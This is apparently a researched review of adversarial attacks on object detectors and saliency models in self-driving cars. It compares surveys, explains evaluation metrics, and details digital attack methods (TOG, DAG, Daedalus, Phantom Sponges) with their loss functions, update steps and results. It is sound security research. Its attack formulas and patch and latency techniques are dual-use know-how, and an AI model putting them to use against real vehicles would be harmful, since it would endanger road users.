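# Adversarial attacks on object detection and saliency models in autonomous vehicles

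## How a vehicle detects objects and what counts as an attack

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that causes a wrong output. In a self-driving or partly automated car, the input is what the cameras, laser scanners and radars receive. The wrong output might be a pedestrian missing from the list of nearby objects, a speed limit of 80 where the sign shows 30, or a lane line that bends towards the verge. An attacker may alter the image data inside the computer, or alter the scene in front of the camera with a printed sticker or projected light.

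Attacks usually target object detectors, which output boxes around the objects in a scene, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A smaller body of work attacks saliency models, which predict where people will look in an image or which object stands out. Whether fooling either kind of model endangers anyone depends on how the rest of the car uses the output.

### From camera frame to steering command

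Much of the research assumes a modular system, a chain of programs in which each passes its result to the next. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for tracing simulated crashes to the module at fault, describes such a chain. At time t, the perception module takes in sensor data I(t) and outputs a set of boxes B(t), one per object. The prediction module uses the boxes to compute expected paths T(t), each a series of future positions. The planning module uses the boxes and paths to compute a route P(t) for the car itself, and the control module converts that route into steering, throttle and brake commands C(t).

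*Perception component design*, part of the documentation for the open-source driving system Autoware, describes a perception system with several detectors and later steps that process their output. A 2D detector draws boxes around objects in each camera frame and need not give distances. Other detectors work in parallel on radar data and on the point cloud from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A merging step combines the detectors' lists of objects. A tracker then gives each object an ID and estimates its velocity, and a prediction step uses the map to extend the track into probable future paths. If a detector misses an object for a short time, an interpolator uses the existing track to keep the object on the list. This is one reason an attack that works on a single frame may have no effect on the road.

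Autoware can also detect obstacles without classifying them. Its obstacle segmentation picks out the lidar points that come from anything the car must avoid. A pattern that hides a pedestrian from the camera model does not change those points.

Vehicle designs differ in when they combine sensor data. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish early fusion of raw data, mid fusion of features (the intermediate values a network computes) and late fusion of finished decisions. Early and mid fusion combine the sensor streams before any independent check, so a disturbance in the camera image can spread into the shared representation. Late fusion keeps each sensor's result separate, which makes cross-checking easier, but it may lose some of the benefit of reasoning over all the sensors together. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous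 Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo describes an encoder that merges camera, lidar and radar inputs over time and outputs objects, which seems to be mid fusion.

Some cars have much less sensor data to fuse than others. Gupta and Passerone list 8 to 11 exterior cameras, no lidar and vision-only perception for Tesla's current hardware, and 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for Waymo's sixth-generation vehicle. The same printed pattern probably has a very different chance of success against each.

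Instead of a modular chain, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo, which has a commercial interest in the claim, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar. Its own design adds an independent layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). An end-to-end network does not have to produce a list of boxes, so an attack on one has to be judged by its effect on the driving. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on such systems, criticises earlier analyses for not following a perturbation through the whole control pipeline.

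The same criticism applies to modular systems. Wang and colleagues give the example of a detector that misses a distant vehicle whose position has no bearing on the car's route, so the model's failure does not make the system fail. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) state more generally that a successful attack on a component does not guarantee harm at the level of the system. This is the reason for distinguishing model-level effects, on one model's output, from system-level effects, on what the whole vehicle does.

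### Inside the detector

For each candidate object, a typical detector outputs four numbers that define a rectangular box, plus a set of class scores. Some models add an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* that class confidence serves this purpose in models without a separate objectness score. The software discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold, so an attacker can make an object disappear from the detector's output by lowering its score below that threshold, without erasing the object from the image.

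Most detectors produce several overlapping boxes for the same object. The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes around one pedestrian are each 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and one is shifted 10 pixels to the side, they share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6.

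Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses IoU to remove duplicate boxes. Within each class, it keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. With a limit of 0.5, NMS would delete the less confident of the two boxes above.

Detectors fall into families according to how they arrive at their boxes:

- One-stage detectors, such as SSD and the YOLO series, predict boxes and classes directly in a single pass. Autoware's 2D camera detector, YOLOX, belongs here. Many one-stage models start from anchor boxes, a grid of preset rectangles that the network shifts and resizes; others do without them.
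- Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may contain something and then refine and classify each proposal. The proposal step gives an attacker an extra point to aim at, because an object that never becomes a proposal never reaches the classifier.
- Transformer detectors, such as DETR, output a set of boxes directly. During training, a matching procedure pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, which discourages duplicates, so these models do not rely on NMS. An attack that works by exploiting NMS has nothing to exploit there.

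### Lanes, signs and traffic lights

Lane detection models output lines or curves, or mark the pixels that belong to lane markings, because a bounding box isn't useful for a lane. The car steers by the resulting geometry, so a small sideways error in a lane line can directly change how it steers, while the same error in a pedestrian's bounding box rarely matters.

Sign recognition usually involves finding the sign and then reading it. Reading is the more fragile step because two speed limits can differ by a single digit. Other sensors also help less with reading than with finding. According to Waymo, its lidar captures geometry and its radar tracks velocity, while its cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Lidar can confirm that a flat plate stands at the roadside, but it is a poor check on the number printed there. A map that stores the speed limit could be a better check.

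Some systems use a map to help detect traffic lights. Autoware's *Reference implementation* runs a map-based detector, then a fine detector, then a colour classifier. A false light where the map has none would probably never reach the classifier.

### Three meanings of "saliency"

The word "saliency" has three meanings, and papers on attacks do not always distinguish them. Wang, Lai and colleagues (2019) distinguish two in *Salient Object Detection in the Deep Learning Era*. Fixation prediction estimates the scattered points where people look in an image; in driving research, these people are often drivers. Salient object detection precisely outlines the whole object that attracts attention. It maps an image of W × H pixels to a saliency map of the same size, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Both kinds of program are saliency models, and an attack on either makes the map wrong.

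The term "saliency map" can also refer to an explanation map, which marks the pixels that most influenced another model's output, such as those that led a detector to report a cyclist. Explanation maps are unrelated to human attention. Engineers use them to inspect a model, so an attack that distorts only the explanation may mislead the engineer without affecting the driving. Explanation maps can also be used to attack the detector. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method named RAD, whose inventors observed that these maps look alike across detectors and aimed their perturbation at the map to fool models they couldn't access.

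Autoware's list of perception functions does not include a saliency model, though other vehicles may use one. Showing that an attack fools a gaze predictor therefore does not by itself show that the attack would affect a car.

### The attack as a search

Let x be the clean image, y the correct output and Θ the weights of the model. Nguyen and colleagues define an attack as the search for a perturbation δ that solves

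δ* = arg min L(x + δ, y; Θ), subject to d(x + δ, x) < ε.

L is the adversarial loss, a number that falls as the output approaches what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants to hide a pedestrian, L could be the highest score of any box on that pedestrian. The function d measures how far the altered image is from the original, and ε is the limit on that distance.

An attacker who has the weights can compute, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it lowers L. The attack then shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers L, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Training a network uses the same calculus but adjusts the weights while holding the images fixed.

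The perturbation's appearance depends on d, which is often the largest change to any single pixel. With ε at 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, this gives faint noise over the whole image that people hardly notice. In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker may instead change pixels by any amount, but only within one region. The patch is plainly visible, and the attacker can print it and stick it to a sign. To make the printed patch work from many distances and in varying light, the attacker minimises the average loss over a range of simulated views.

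Fog and low sun can make a detector miss objects, but they are not attacks because nobody intends that effect. Gupta and Passerone treat weather as a condition that can amplify or mask an attack. Whether graffiti on a stop sign counts as an attack depends on what the vandal intended. Tampering with a model's training data is also a threat, but it falls outside this definition because it changes the model rather than its input.

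### Goals, knowledge and access

Attackers of a detector can pursue several goals, for which the literature has no settled names:

- A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object. It is the obvious route to a collision.
- An appearing attack produces an object that is not there, with sudden braking as the likely consequence.
- A misclassification attack leaves the box in place and changes the class. For signs this can be as serious as hiding. For a lorry that the detector reports as a bus, it may not matter at all.
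- A latency attack slows the detector down. Nguyen and colleagues describe one that fabricates so many boxes that NMS takes too long to sort them, which matters in a car because a correct answer can arrive too late to use.

What an attacker can do depends heavily on how much he knows about the model. In a white-box attack, he has full access to it, including its weights. In a black-box attack, he knows nothing about the model's internals, though he may be able to submit images and see the boxes and scores it returns. Gray-box attacks lie in between; the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights. Without the weights, he can compute the perturbation on a substitute model and rely on transfer, which means that an attack computed on one model also works on another. Using several substitutes at once improves the odds. He may also be able to query the target repeatedly. In one evaluation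 that Nguyen and colleagues cite, two attacks used between 50 and 100 queries per image and a third used more than 600. Each query adds to the risk of discovery.

Attacks also differ in how much access to the vehicle they require, regardless of what the attacker knows about the model. A digital attack alters pixels after the camera has captured them, so on a real car the attacker would first have to break into the computer, and someone with that much control may have simpler ways to cause a crash. A physical attack needs no break-in. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed to attack a camera as low, since a printed patch in its line of sight is enough. They rate lidar as medium, because it requires a calibrated laser, and radar as medium to high, because it requires a programmable radio transmitter. These ratings are two experts' judgements of the effort involved and give little information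 about how often such attacks succeed.

### How studies measure success

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. A reported box counts as right if its IoU with a real object of the same class reaches a threshold. Suppose a test contains four pedestrians, A to D, and the detector reports four boxes, in order of confidence:

| Rank | What the box covers | IoU | Right at 0.5 | Right at 0.75 |
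|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian A | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| 2 | Pedestrian B | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| 3 | A lamp post | 0 | no | no |
| 4 | Pedestrian C | 0.6 | yes | no |

The detector misses pedestrian D. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and average precision is higher when a detector ranks its correct boxes above its wrong ones. A common way to compute it is to go down the ranked list, note the precision at each correct box, add up these values and divide by the number of real objects. At a threshold of 0.5 this gives (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.69. At 0.75 it gives (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.50. Mean average precision (mAP) averages such values over thresholds and classes; here, with one class and two thresholds, it is 0.59. Nguyen and colleagues warn that definitions vary somewhat between papers.

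If an attack hides pedestrian B and leaves the other boxes unchanged, the two values drop to 0.42 and 0.25, and mAP falls from 0.59 to 0.33.

The attack success rate for the same event depends on how a study defines success. The detector had found three pedestrians and the attack removed one, so the rate is 33% if only previously detected pedestrians count. A study that counts every pedestrian missing from the attacked output would report 50%, because it would include D, whom the detector had missed before the attack. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a definition under which an attack succeeds only if it suppresses all the boxes in an image. If the four pedestrians share one image, that rate is zero. Success rates from different papers can't be compared without checking their definitions, and neither these rates nor mAP show whether pedestrian B was in front of the car or on the far pavement.

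### Who can correct an error

The engineering society SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5), according to the roles of the human and the system. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 2 as continuous assistance with both speed and steering while "you drive, you monitor". At Level 3, the system drives and the human must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within a limited service area, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere. NHTSA states that consumers cannot buy a Level 4 or Level 5 vehicle today, so a private car is at most Level 3. Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4.

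SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes automatic emergency braking from the scale because it intervenes only for a moment. It still acts on sensor data, so an attack could affect even a car that is not considered autonomous.

At Level 2, the driver is supposed to catch the detector's mistakes. The SAE levels describe a person's expected role, and SAE is explicit that a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes a crash in Jiangxi Province in October 2025, in which a Changan car in assisted mode failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer in its lane. The driver had taken his hands off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and a family of three died. The crash did not involve an attacker, but a successful hiding attack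 would put the driver in the same situation.

A driverless car has no such person on board, so the other sensors, the tracker, or a check on the planned path like Waymo's must correct the error. Remote staff can help to some extent. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, describes remote assistance as an important function for Level 4 and 5 vehicles in its announcement of training guidance (AVSC (2026)). But a remote assistant has to learn of an error before correcting it, and a pedestrian missing from the object list would not by itself trigger a request for help.

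## What the surveys cover and leave out

Experiments are needed to show whether a tracker, a second sensor or an attentive driver would correct a detector's error. Most readers learn about those experiments through surveys, which differ so much in what they include that two careful surveys of the same years can have little in common.

Six surveys cover most of this research. Amirkhani, Karimi and Banitalebi-Dehkordi (2022), in *A survey on adversarial attacks and defenses for object detection*, review work on detectors, including work specific to vehicles. Nguyen and colleagues also cover detectors, in driving and elsewhere. Badjie and colleagues (2024) review attacks on driving systems' image classifiers, which give each image one label and draw no boxes. Chi, Msahli and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, focus on physical attacks.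 Gupta and Passerone cover a vehicle's vision system from its training data to its use on the road.

The sixth is *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022). "SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", security researchers' term for this kind of survey. Zhang and colleagues' *SoK* is a separate, later work. Shen and colleagues use "semantic" security to mean attacks that start from something an attacker can do in the world and that could change how the vehicle drives.

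A seventh survey, *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, helps in judging the others. It documents its selection step by step and comments on 13 earlier surveys, including those by Badjie and colleagues and by Amirkhani and colleagues.

| Survey | Scope | Period and number of works | How the authors sort attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amirkhani and colleagues | Object detectors, with applications in vehicles | Published 2022 | – |
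| Nguyen and colleagues | Object detectors in general, mainly digital attacks | 23 attacks, 2017–2023 | Attacker's knowledge and goal, type of detector, component attacked, form of the perturbation |
| Badjie and colleagues | Image classifiers in driving | Published 2024 | Attack type; defences as proactive or reactive |
| Chi and colleagues | Physical attacks on perception | Published 2025 | Several labels per attack, along four dimensions |
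| Gupta and Passerone | Vehicle vision systems, including training data | Published 2026 | Three attack surfaces, eight attack vectors |
| Shen and colleagues | Attacks and defences relevant to whole driving systems | 53 papers, mainly 2017–2021 | Component attacked, goal, means, attacker's knowledge |
| Lopez Pellicer and colleagues | Vision in autonomous systems, including robots | 237 papers, 1988 to May 2025 | Stage of the model's life, exposure, layer of the system |

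The next table compares the six surveys by topic. A dash means that the survey's abstract and stated scope don't show whether it covers the topic. The two "no" entries for Badjie and colleagues and for Amirkhani and colleagues are based on Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, who found that neither survey traces attacks through the rest of the vehicle.

| Survey | Pedestrians | Signs | Lanes | Saliency models | Physical tests | Whole-vehicle effects |
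|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amirkhani and colleagues | – | – | – | – | cited | no |
| Nguyen and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | 3 of 23 attacks | no |
| Badjie and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | no |
| Chi and colleagues | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Gupta and Passerone | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | in part |
| Shen and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

### How the authors chose their papers

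Shen and colleagues searched every paper list from 2017 to 2021 at the leading conferences in security, computer vision, machine learning and robotics, and added a few well-known papers from elsewhere. They left out studies that alter pixels digitally without explaining how an attacker could do this to a car, and studies of models that representative driving systems don't use, such as general image classifiers. The second exclusion rules out much of what Badjie and colleagues review.

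A survey's cut-off date also affects what it covers. Shen and colleagues found no attacks on availability, a category that includes latency attacks, but Nguyen and colleagues list one from 2023. Shen and colleagues also wrote that end-to-end driving networks existed only for demonstration, and almost all the attacks they found target modular systems. Several companies are now developing end-to-end systems, so these counts probably understate how much that design matters.

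Nguyen and colleagues make nearly the opposite choice, concentrating on digital attacks because, they argue, physical attacks are often digital ones adjusted for lighting, angle and distance. This describes a printed patch well, but it fits less well the attacks on the camera itself that Shen and colleagues list, such as translucent film on the lens and sound waves aimed at the image stabiliser. Of the 23 attacks in Nguyen and colleagues' table, 20 are purely digital. The test images usually come from PASCAL VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs, so a successful attack on the class "person" may not involve a person near a road.

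Chi and colleagues focus on physical attacks because, they argue, defenders usually have the advantage in the digital world but lose it in the physical world, where attackers can act covertly more easily. *A comprehensive survey of physical adversarial vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also concentrates on physical attacks, and groups attack tasks by traffic element. This focus brings the evidence closer to real road conditions but gives up the controlled comparisons that digital experiments allow, in which researchers run the same images through many detectors.

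Badjie and colleagues' focus on classifiers is also a limitation, because a classifier test typically starts from an image that the sign already fills. Success in such a test is little evidence of whether a car would have found the sign.

Gupta and Passerone organise their survey around five research questions, and their introduction describes no search procedure. Their eight attack vectors include data poisoning, model theft and membership inference (finding out whether a given record was in the training data). Only one, evasion, is an adversarial attack as defined here. This breadth suits an engineer who has to secure a whole system, but the number of attack vectors doesn't indicate how many ways there are to hide a pedestrian from a detector.

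Lopez Pellicer and colleagues followed PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews. From 1,041 records they removed 99 duplicates, rejected 614 on title and abstract, and dropped 91 after reading the full text. Of the remaining 237 papers, 158 are about computer vision in general and 79 are about autonomous systems. Only 19 of those 79 are about attacks rather than defences, datasets or background, so the total of 237 overstates the amount of evidence about attacks on vehicles more than tenfold. Shen and colleagues, whose search ended more than three years earlier, found 48 papers presenting new attacks, partly because they also included attacks on lidar and satellite positioning.

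None of these methods can recover attacks that went unpublished because they failed. Among the 53 papers that Shen and colleagues survey, the clearest negative result comes from the oldest, a 2017 paper in which Lu and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples were no cause for worry in object detection for autonomous vehicles. Shen and colleagues present this as an early belief that two papers overturned in 2018 with physical demonstrations. They do not, however, list either paper among those that tested a whole driving system. The 2018 papers showed that physical attacks can fool detectors, but they did not test whether Lu and colleagues were also wrong about vehicles.

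The surveys do not build on one another much, either. Gupta and Passerone position their work against 13 earlier publications, none of them among the other five surveys compared above. Some of the 13 are not surveys; one is an experiment by Cao and colleagues on fooling a camera and a lidar together. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues present theirs as the first systematic, layered analysis to join general research on adversarial attacks with research on autonomous systems. The 13 predecessors they discuss do not include the survey by Shen and colleagues, even though it focused on system-level effects.

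The surveys draw on many of the same experiments. For example, the surveys by Shen and colleagues and by Gupta and Passerone both include Chen and colleagues' altered stop signs and Sato and colleagues' road patch. When two surveys report that an attack works, both may be based on a single experiment.

### Saliency models as a target

Shen and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both tabulate the attacks they cover by target, and neither table includes a saliency model.

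The evidence for the other four surveys is indirect. No saliency model appears in the abstracts of Chi and colleagues or Amirkhani and colleagues, in Gupta and Passerone's stated scope, or in Lopez Pellicer and colleagues' description of the review by Badjie and colleagues. Abstracts omit a great deal, so this is weak evidence that the surveys leave saliency models out. Amirkhani and colleagues do cite at least four papers on salient object detection, but the titles suggest that these papers present methods for finding salient objects rather than attacks on those methods.

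A keyword search for "saliency" can easily turn up attacks that don't target saliency models. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, for example, is a well-known attack on image classifiers. It gets its name because it ranks pixels by their influence on the classifier's output and changes the most influential ones. RAD likewise targets a detector rather than a saliency model.

The absence may partly reflect the selection rules. Shen and colleagues considered only components that representative driving systems contain, which would probably exclude a gaze predictor. Wang, Lai and colleagues do test the robustness of saliency models in their survey of salient object detection, but that survey belongs to a different literature, so a reader who relied on the driving surveys would not come across it.

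### Gaps the authors report

Nguyen and colleagues explain why readers cannot rank attacks by the figures in the original papers. The papers differ in the detectors and images used, and the images may be all or part of a public dataset or the researchers' own video. Some papers cover attacks on every class and others on only one. Some allow the attacker between 5,000 and 100,000 queries, which Nguyen and colleagues consider impractical.

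Nguyen and colleagues' own benchmark reports the percentage fall in mAP, so a drop from 60 to 45 and a drop from 40 to 30 both count as 25%. This adjusts for detectors' different starting levels but not for attacks' different goals. An attack meant to change one object's class may succeed and barely move the mAP. They left out the share of successfully attacked images because it has no common definition.

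Missing code makes the problem worse. Nguyen and colleagues list 23 attacks in their table, 12 of which had public code, and they managed to evaluate five. They rewrote the program for one of the five and used a third party's version for another, so they warn that their results may differ from the original ones. The remaining code was out of date or lacked instructions for running it, and writing to its authors did not help.

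Shen and colleagues found a similar shortage in security research, where 7 of 34 conference papers had public source code. For attacks on sensors, the figure was 1 of 12. More than half of the papers from computer vision and machine-learning conferences had public code. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to hardware. A research group can post a patch-generating program online, but to share a laser rig it must also provide circuit diagrams, parts lists and setup instructions.

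They consider the lack of system-level tests the most serious gap. They counted 63 entries, listing a paper more than once if it attacked several components or also proposed a defence. Only 16 entries, or 25%, included a test of the whole driving system. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%. Earlier surveys had found such tests in all the attack papers on drones and in 94% of those on speech and speaker recognition.

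Cost explains part of this. Shen and colleagues cite a price of $250,000 for a vehicle equipped for such research, not including the test track and safety precautions. Simulation is much cheaper, though researchers still have to adapt the simulator to each attack. The counts mostly stop at 2021, so they describe the field's first five years and not its present state, but *AD²* repeated the complaint in 2026 for end-to-end systems.

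System-level tests also need agreed conditions. A car needs more distance to stop on a motorway than on a local road, so the same missed object can cause a crash in one test and a late but safe stop in another. Shen and colleagues argue that results are comparable only if researchers use the same scenarios and calculate the outcome the same way.

Physical tests also lack a common standard, and Nguyen and colleagues call for a benchmark. They point out that Hingun and colleagues, who tried a cheaper substitute by rendering adversarial stickers onto photographs of road signs, did not check how closely the rendered images match real ones.

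More than 86% of the entries in Shen and colleagues' survey targeted perception, and none targeted the modules that predict other road users' movements or plan the car's route. Researchers had good reason to start with perception, because an attacker outside the car can reach the sensors most directly. But an attacker could also drive his own car in a way that misleads the prediction module while every detector works correctly. Such an attack does not fit naturally into surveys organised around detectors or image classifiers.

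### Documented and asserted consequences

Surveys of this subject usually open by warning of danger to life. Sometimes the warning is based on an experiment in which the danger, or a simulated version of it, occurred, and sometimes only on plausibility. Readers have to follow the references to find out which.

Gupta and Passerone cite two crashes as evidence that vision models lack robustness: a fatal one in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot, and one in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber vehicle hit a pedestrian. They describe neither as an attack. For the Florida crash they cite another survey, by Girdhar and colleagues, instead of an accident investigation. The crashes show that perception can fail with grave results, but they are not evidence that anyone has caused such a failure on purpose. Their place at the start of a survey of attacks could easily suggest otherwise.

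A claim about lane keeping is better supported. Citing Sato and colleagues, Gupta and Passerone report that a patch resembling dirt on the road shifts the detected lane to the left and makes the car steer that way. Shen and colleagues list the lane attack from Sato's group, which has public code, among those tested on a driving system in simulation. The steering error has therefore been documented, at least in simulation.

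Gupta and Passerone's account of phantom attacks, in which an electronic display shows a false pedestrian or speed limit, is harder to trace. They write that such images cause vehicles to brake suddenly or to speed, but they give the same reference number as for the lane study, with different authors' names, so at least one of the two citations must be wrong. The effect is plausible. Shen and colleagues list a real-vehicle test in which Nassi and colleagues showed false objects on digital billboards, but the reference in Gupta and Passerone's later survey does not lead to it.

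Lopez Pellicer and colleagues make a more general claim in their introduction, that a weakness in perception "rarely remains isolated" and that sensor fusion or route planning can amplify it until the system fails. They cite no experiment for this there. Shen and colleagues report contrary evidence from Jia and colleagues, who estimated that an attack on camera detection alone could succeed up to 98% of the time and still fail to affect the tracker's results.

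An attack that works in most single frames can still fail to make a tracker drop an object. Suppose a tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it in 30 consecutive frames, and an attack works in 90% of frames, independently of one another. The chance that it works in all 30 frames of a given run is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. Real frames are not independent, because a patch that fools the detector at 20 metres will often still fool it a moment later at 19, so the true chance could be much higher. How much higher depends on the patch, the tracker and the approach speed, and can't be calculated from a success rate averaged over single images.

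## Digital experiments on object detectors

Most success rates for single images come from digital experiments, in which researchers alter the pixels of stored images and run a detector on the result. These experiments are easy enough to repeat on thousands of images and many detectors. They also favor the attacker, because printing, camera lenses and weather do not alter the perturbation before it reaches the model.

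### Losses, steps and limits

A detector's training loss measures how wrong its output is, so an attacker can use it almost unchanged. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, set out the loss for YOLOv3, a one-stage detector that scores thousands of candidate boxes per image. It has three parts:

- The objectness loss compares each box's objectness score C with the right answer. The penalty is −ln C if the box should contain an object and −ln(1 − C) if it should not.
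- The box loss adds up the squared errors in the position of the box's centre and in the square roots of its width and height.
- The classification loss applies the same logarithmic penalty to the probability of each class.

A toy example shows how faint changes add up. Suppose the detector gives a pedestrian's box an objectness score of 0.92. The network computes this score from a raw number z, the logit, using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so the logit is 2.44. Suppose also that the logit depends linearly on 1,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, with weights whose mean absolute value is 0.1. The attacker changes every pixel by 10/255, decreasing those with positive weights and increasing those with negative weights. Each change lowers the logit, which falls by a total of 1,000 × 0.1 × 10/255 = 3.92, to −1.48. The score is now about 0.19, below the threshold of 0.25 that many YOLO models use,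 so the detector no longer reports the pedestrian.

If the attacker instead chose each direction at random, most of the changes would cancel out. With every weight at 0.1 or −0.1, the logit would typically move by about √1,000 × 0.1 × 10/255 = 0.12, and the score would stay within about 0.01 of its original value.

A real network is not linear, so the weights in this example hold only near the starting image. The attacker therefore takes small steps and recalculates after each one. Chow and colleagues use the update

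x′(t+1) = Π[x′(t) − α · sign(∂L*/∂x′(t))].

L* is the loss for the output the attacker wants. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel moves by the full step α. The projection Π then keeps every pixel within ε of its clean value.

Chow and colleagues set the perturbation limit ε to 0.031 (about 8/255) and the step size α to 0.008, and took ten steps. A pixel that starts at 0.500 can therefore end anywhere between 0.469 and 0.531. If its gradient keeps the same sign, three steps take it to 0.524 and a fourth to 0.532, which the projection cuts back to 0.531. The remaining steps let a pixel move back if its gradient changes sign.

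### One loss, several goals

Chow and colleagues obtain different attacks by changing the answer that goes into the loss:

- For a hiding attack, they enter an empty list of objects and minimise the loss, which drives every objectness score towards zero.
- For an appearing attack, they enter the detector's own output for the clean image and maximise the loss.
- For a misclassification attack, they keep that output but give each object a wrong class, either the least likely one or the runner-up, and minimise the loss.

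*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) describes an untargeted version of TOG, which counts any wrong output as a success.

The hiding attack cut YOLOv3's mAP on the COCO photographs from 54.89 to 0.51. The appearing attack cut it to 5.89, because the many false boxes it adds sharply reduce precision even when the detector still finds the real objects. The hiding attack was slightly less effective against SSD. On PASCAL VOC, it cut the mAP of the larger of two SSD models from 79.83 to 9.90.

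All these attacks compute a new perturbation for every image. Chow and colleagues also trained a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to hide the objects in any image, on 12,800 images. It was weaker than the per-image attacks but still severe, leaving YOLOv3 with an mAP of 12.73 on COCO. Training took eight hours for one model, but adding the finished pattern to a new image took 0.00136 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for the per-image hiding attack.

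They call this a black-box attack because applying the pattern requires no access to the model. This is a loose use of the term, since they computed each pattern with the weights of the detector they then attacked.

### Attacks on region proposals

Two-stage detectors can be hard to attack because changing the image may change which regions the first stage proposes, and the second stage may still classify the new regions correctly. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) addressed this by attacking far more proposals than the detector normally keeps. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), loosens the first stage's removal of duplicates, which raises the number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. It then attacks every proposal that overlaps a real object and gives that object's class a score above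 0.1. Almost any new proposal then lies within a few pixels of one that DAG has already attacked.

DAG assigns each proposal n a random wrong class and minimises

L = Σ [score of the right class for n − score of the wrong class for n].

At each step of DAG, only the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly contribute to the gradient. DAG scales each step so that no pixel changes by more than half a brightness level out of 255, and it stops when no correctly classified proposals remain or after 150 steps. It uses no projection, but the small steps and the early stop, usually after 40 to 50 steps, keep the perturbation faint.

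On PASCAL VOC, DAG reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN model from 69.14 to 5.92. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it to the image, the mAP was 68.68, almost the clean value. This control rules out the amount of noise alone as the cause of the drop.

DAG attacks the classification of the proposals, but Nguyen and colleagues describe two attacks that target the first stage instead. R-AP lowers the objectness scores of the proposals and distorts their shapes, while G-UAP is a universal perturbation that makes the first stage classify objects as background. Neither was among the five attacks they managed to run, so their benchmark doesn't show how these compare with TOG.

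### Attacks on duplicate removal

Non-maximum suppression deletes a box only if it overlaps a more confident one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, exploit this by making the boxes shrink. For a box with confidence c, width w and height h in an image of W × H pixels, their preferred loss averages

(c − 1)² + (w·h / (W·H))²

over all boxes of the classes under attack. The first term raises the confidence so that the box passes the threshold, and the second reduces its area. With a limit of 0.5, NMS deletes one of two 40 × 100-pixel boxes that lie 10 pixels apart. If both shrink to 8 × 20 pixels around the same centres, they no longer touch and NMS keeps both.

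Against YOLOv3, Daedalus raised the share of false boxes to as much as 99.9% and lowered mAP to zero at all but the weakest settings. A softer variant of NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, did not help against the attack. The evidence is thin, however, because Wang and colleagues tested 10 images at each strength and 100 at two of the strengths. Each adversarial image took about 1,337 seconds (22 minutes) to compute. A version of the loss that directly measured the overlap of every pair of boxes took 2,376 seconds and succeeded less often at high strengths.

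### Slowing the detector and the tracker

The same weakness allows latency attacks. If no boxes overlap, NMS removes only one box from the queue in each round and compares it with all the rest. n boxes therefore require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 3,000 for 80 boxes and 40 million for 9,000. By this count the growth is quadratic, although *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) describes it as factorial.

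"Phantom Sponges" uses a universal perturbation designed to add thousands of tiny false boxes while preserving the real detections, so that nobody notices the attack. On the BDD driving dataset, one setting increased the number of boxes passed to non-maximum suppression (NMS) from 80 to about 9,000 and preserved 77% of the original detections. Processing time rose by 45%.

A stronger setting of the attack raised the time per frame in 15 driving videos from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, which cut the rate from about 40 frames a second to 16. Shapira and colleagues call this a 251% increase, but processing took about 2.5 times as long, which is an increase of 152%. On BDD, the same setting preserved only 18% of the original detections, so the large slowdown and the undisturbed detections came from different versions of the attack.

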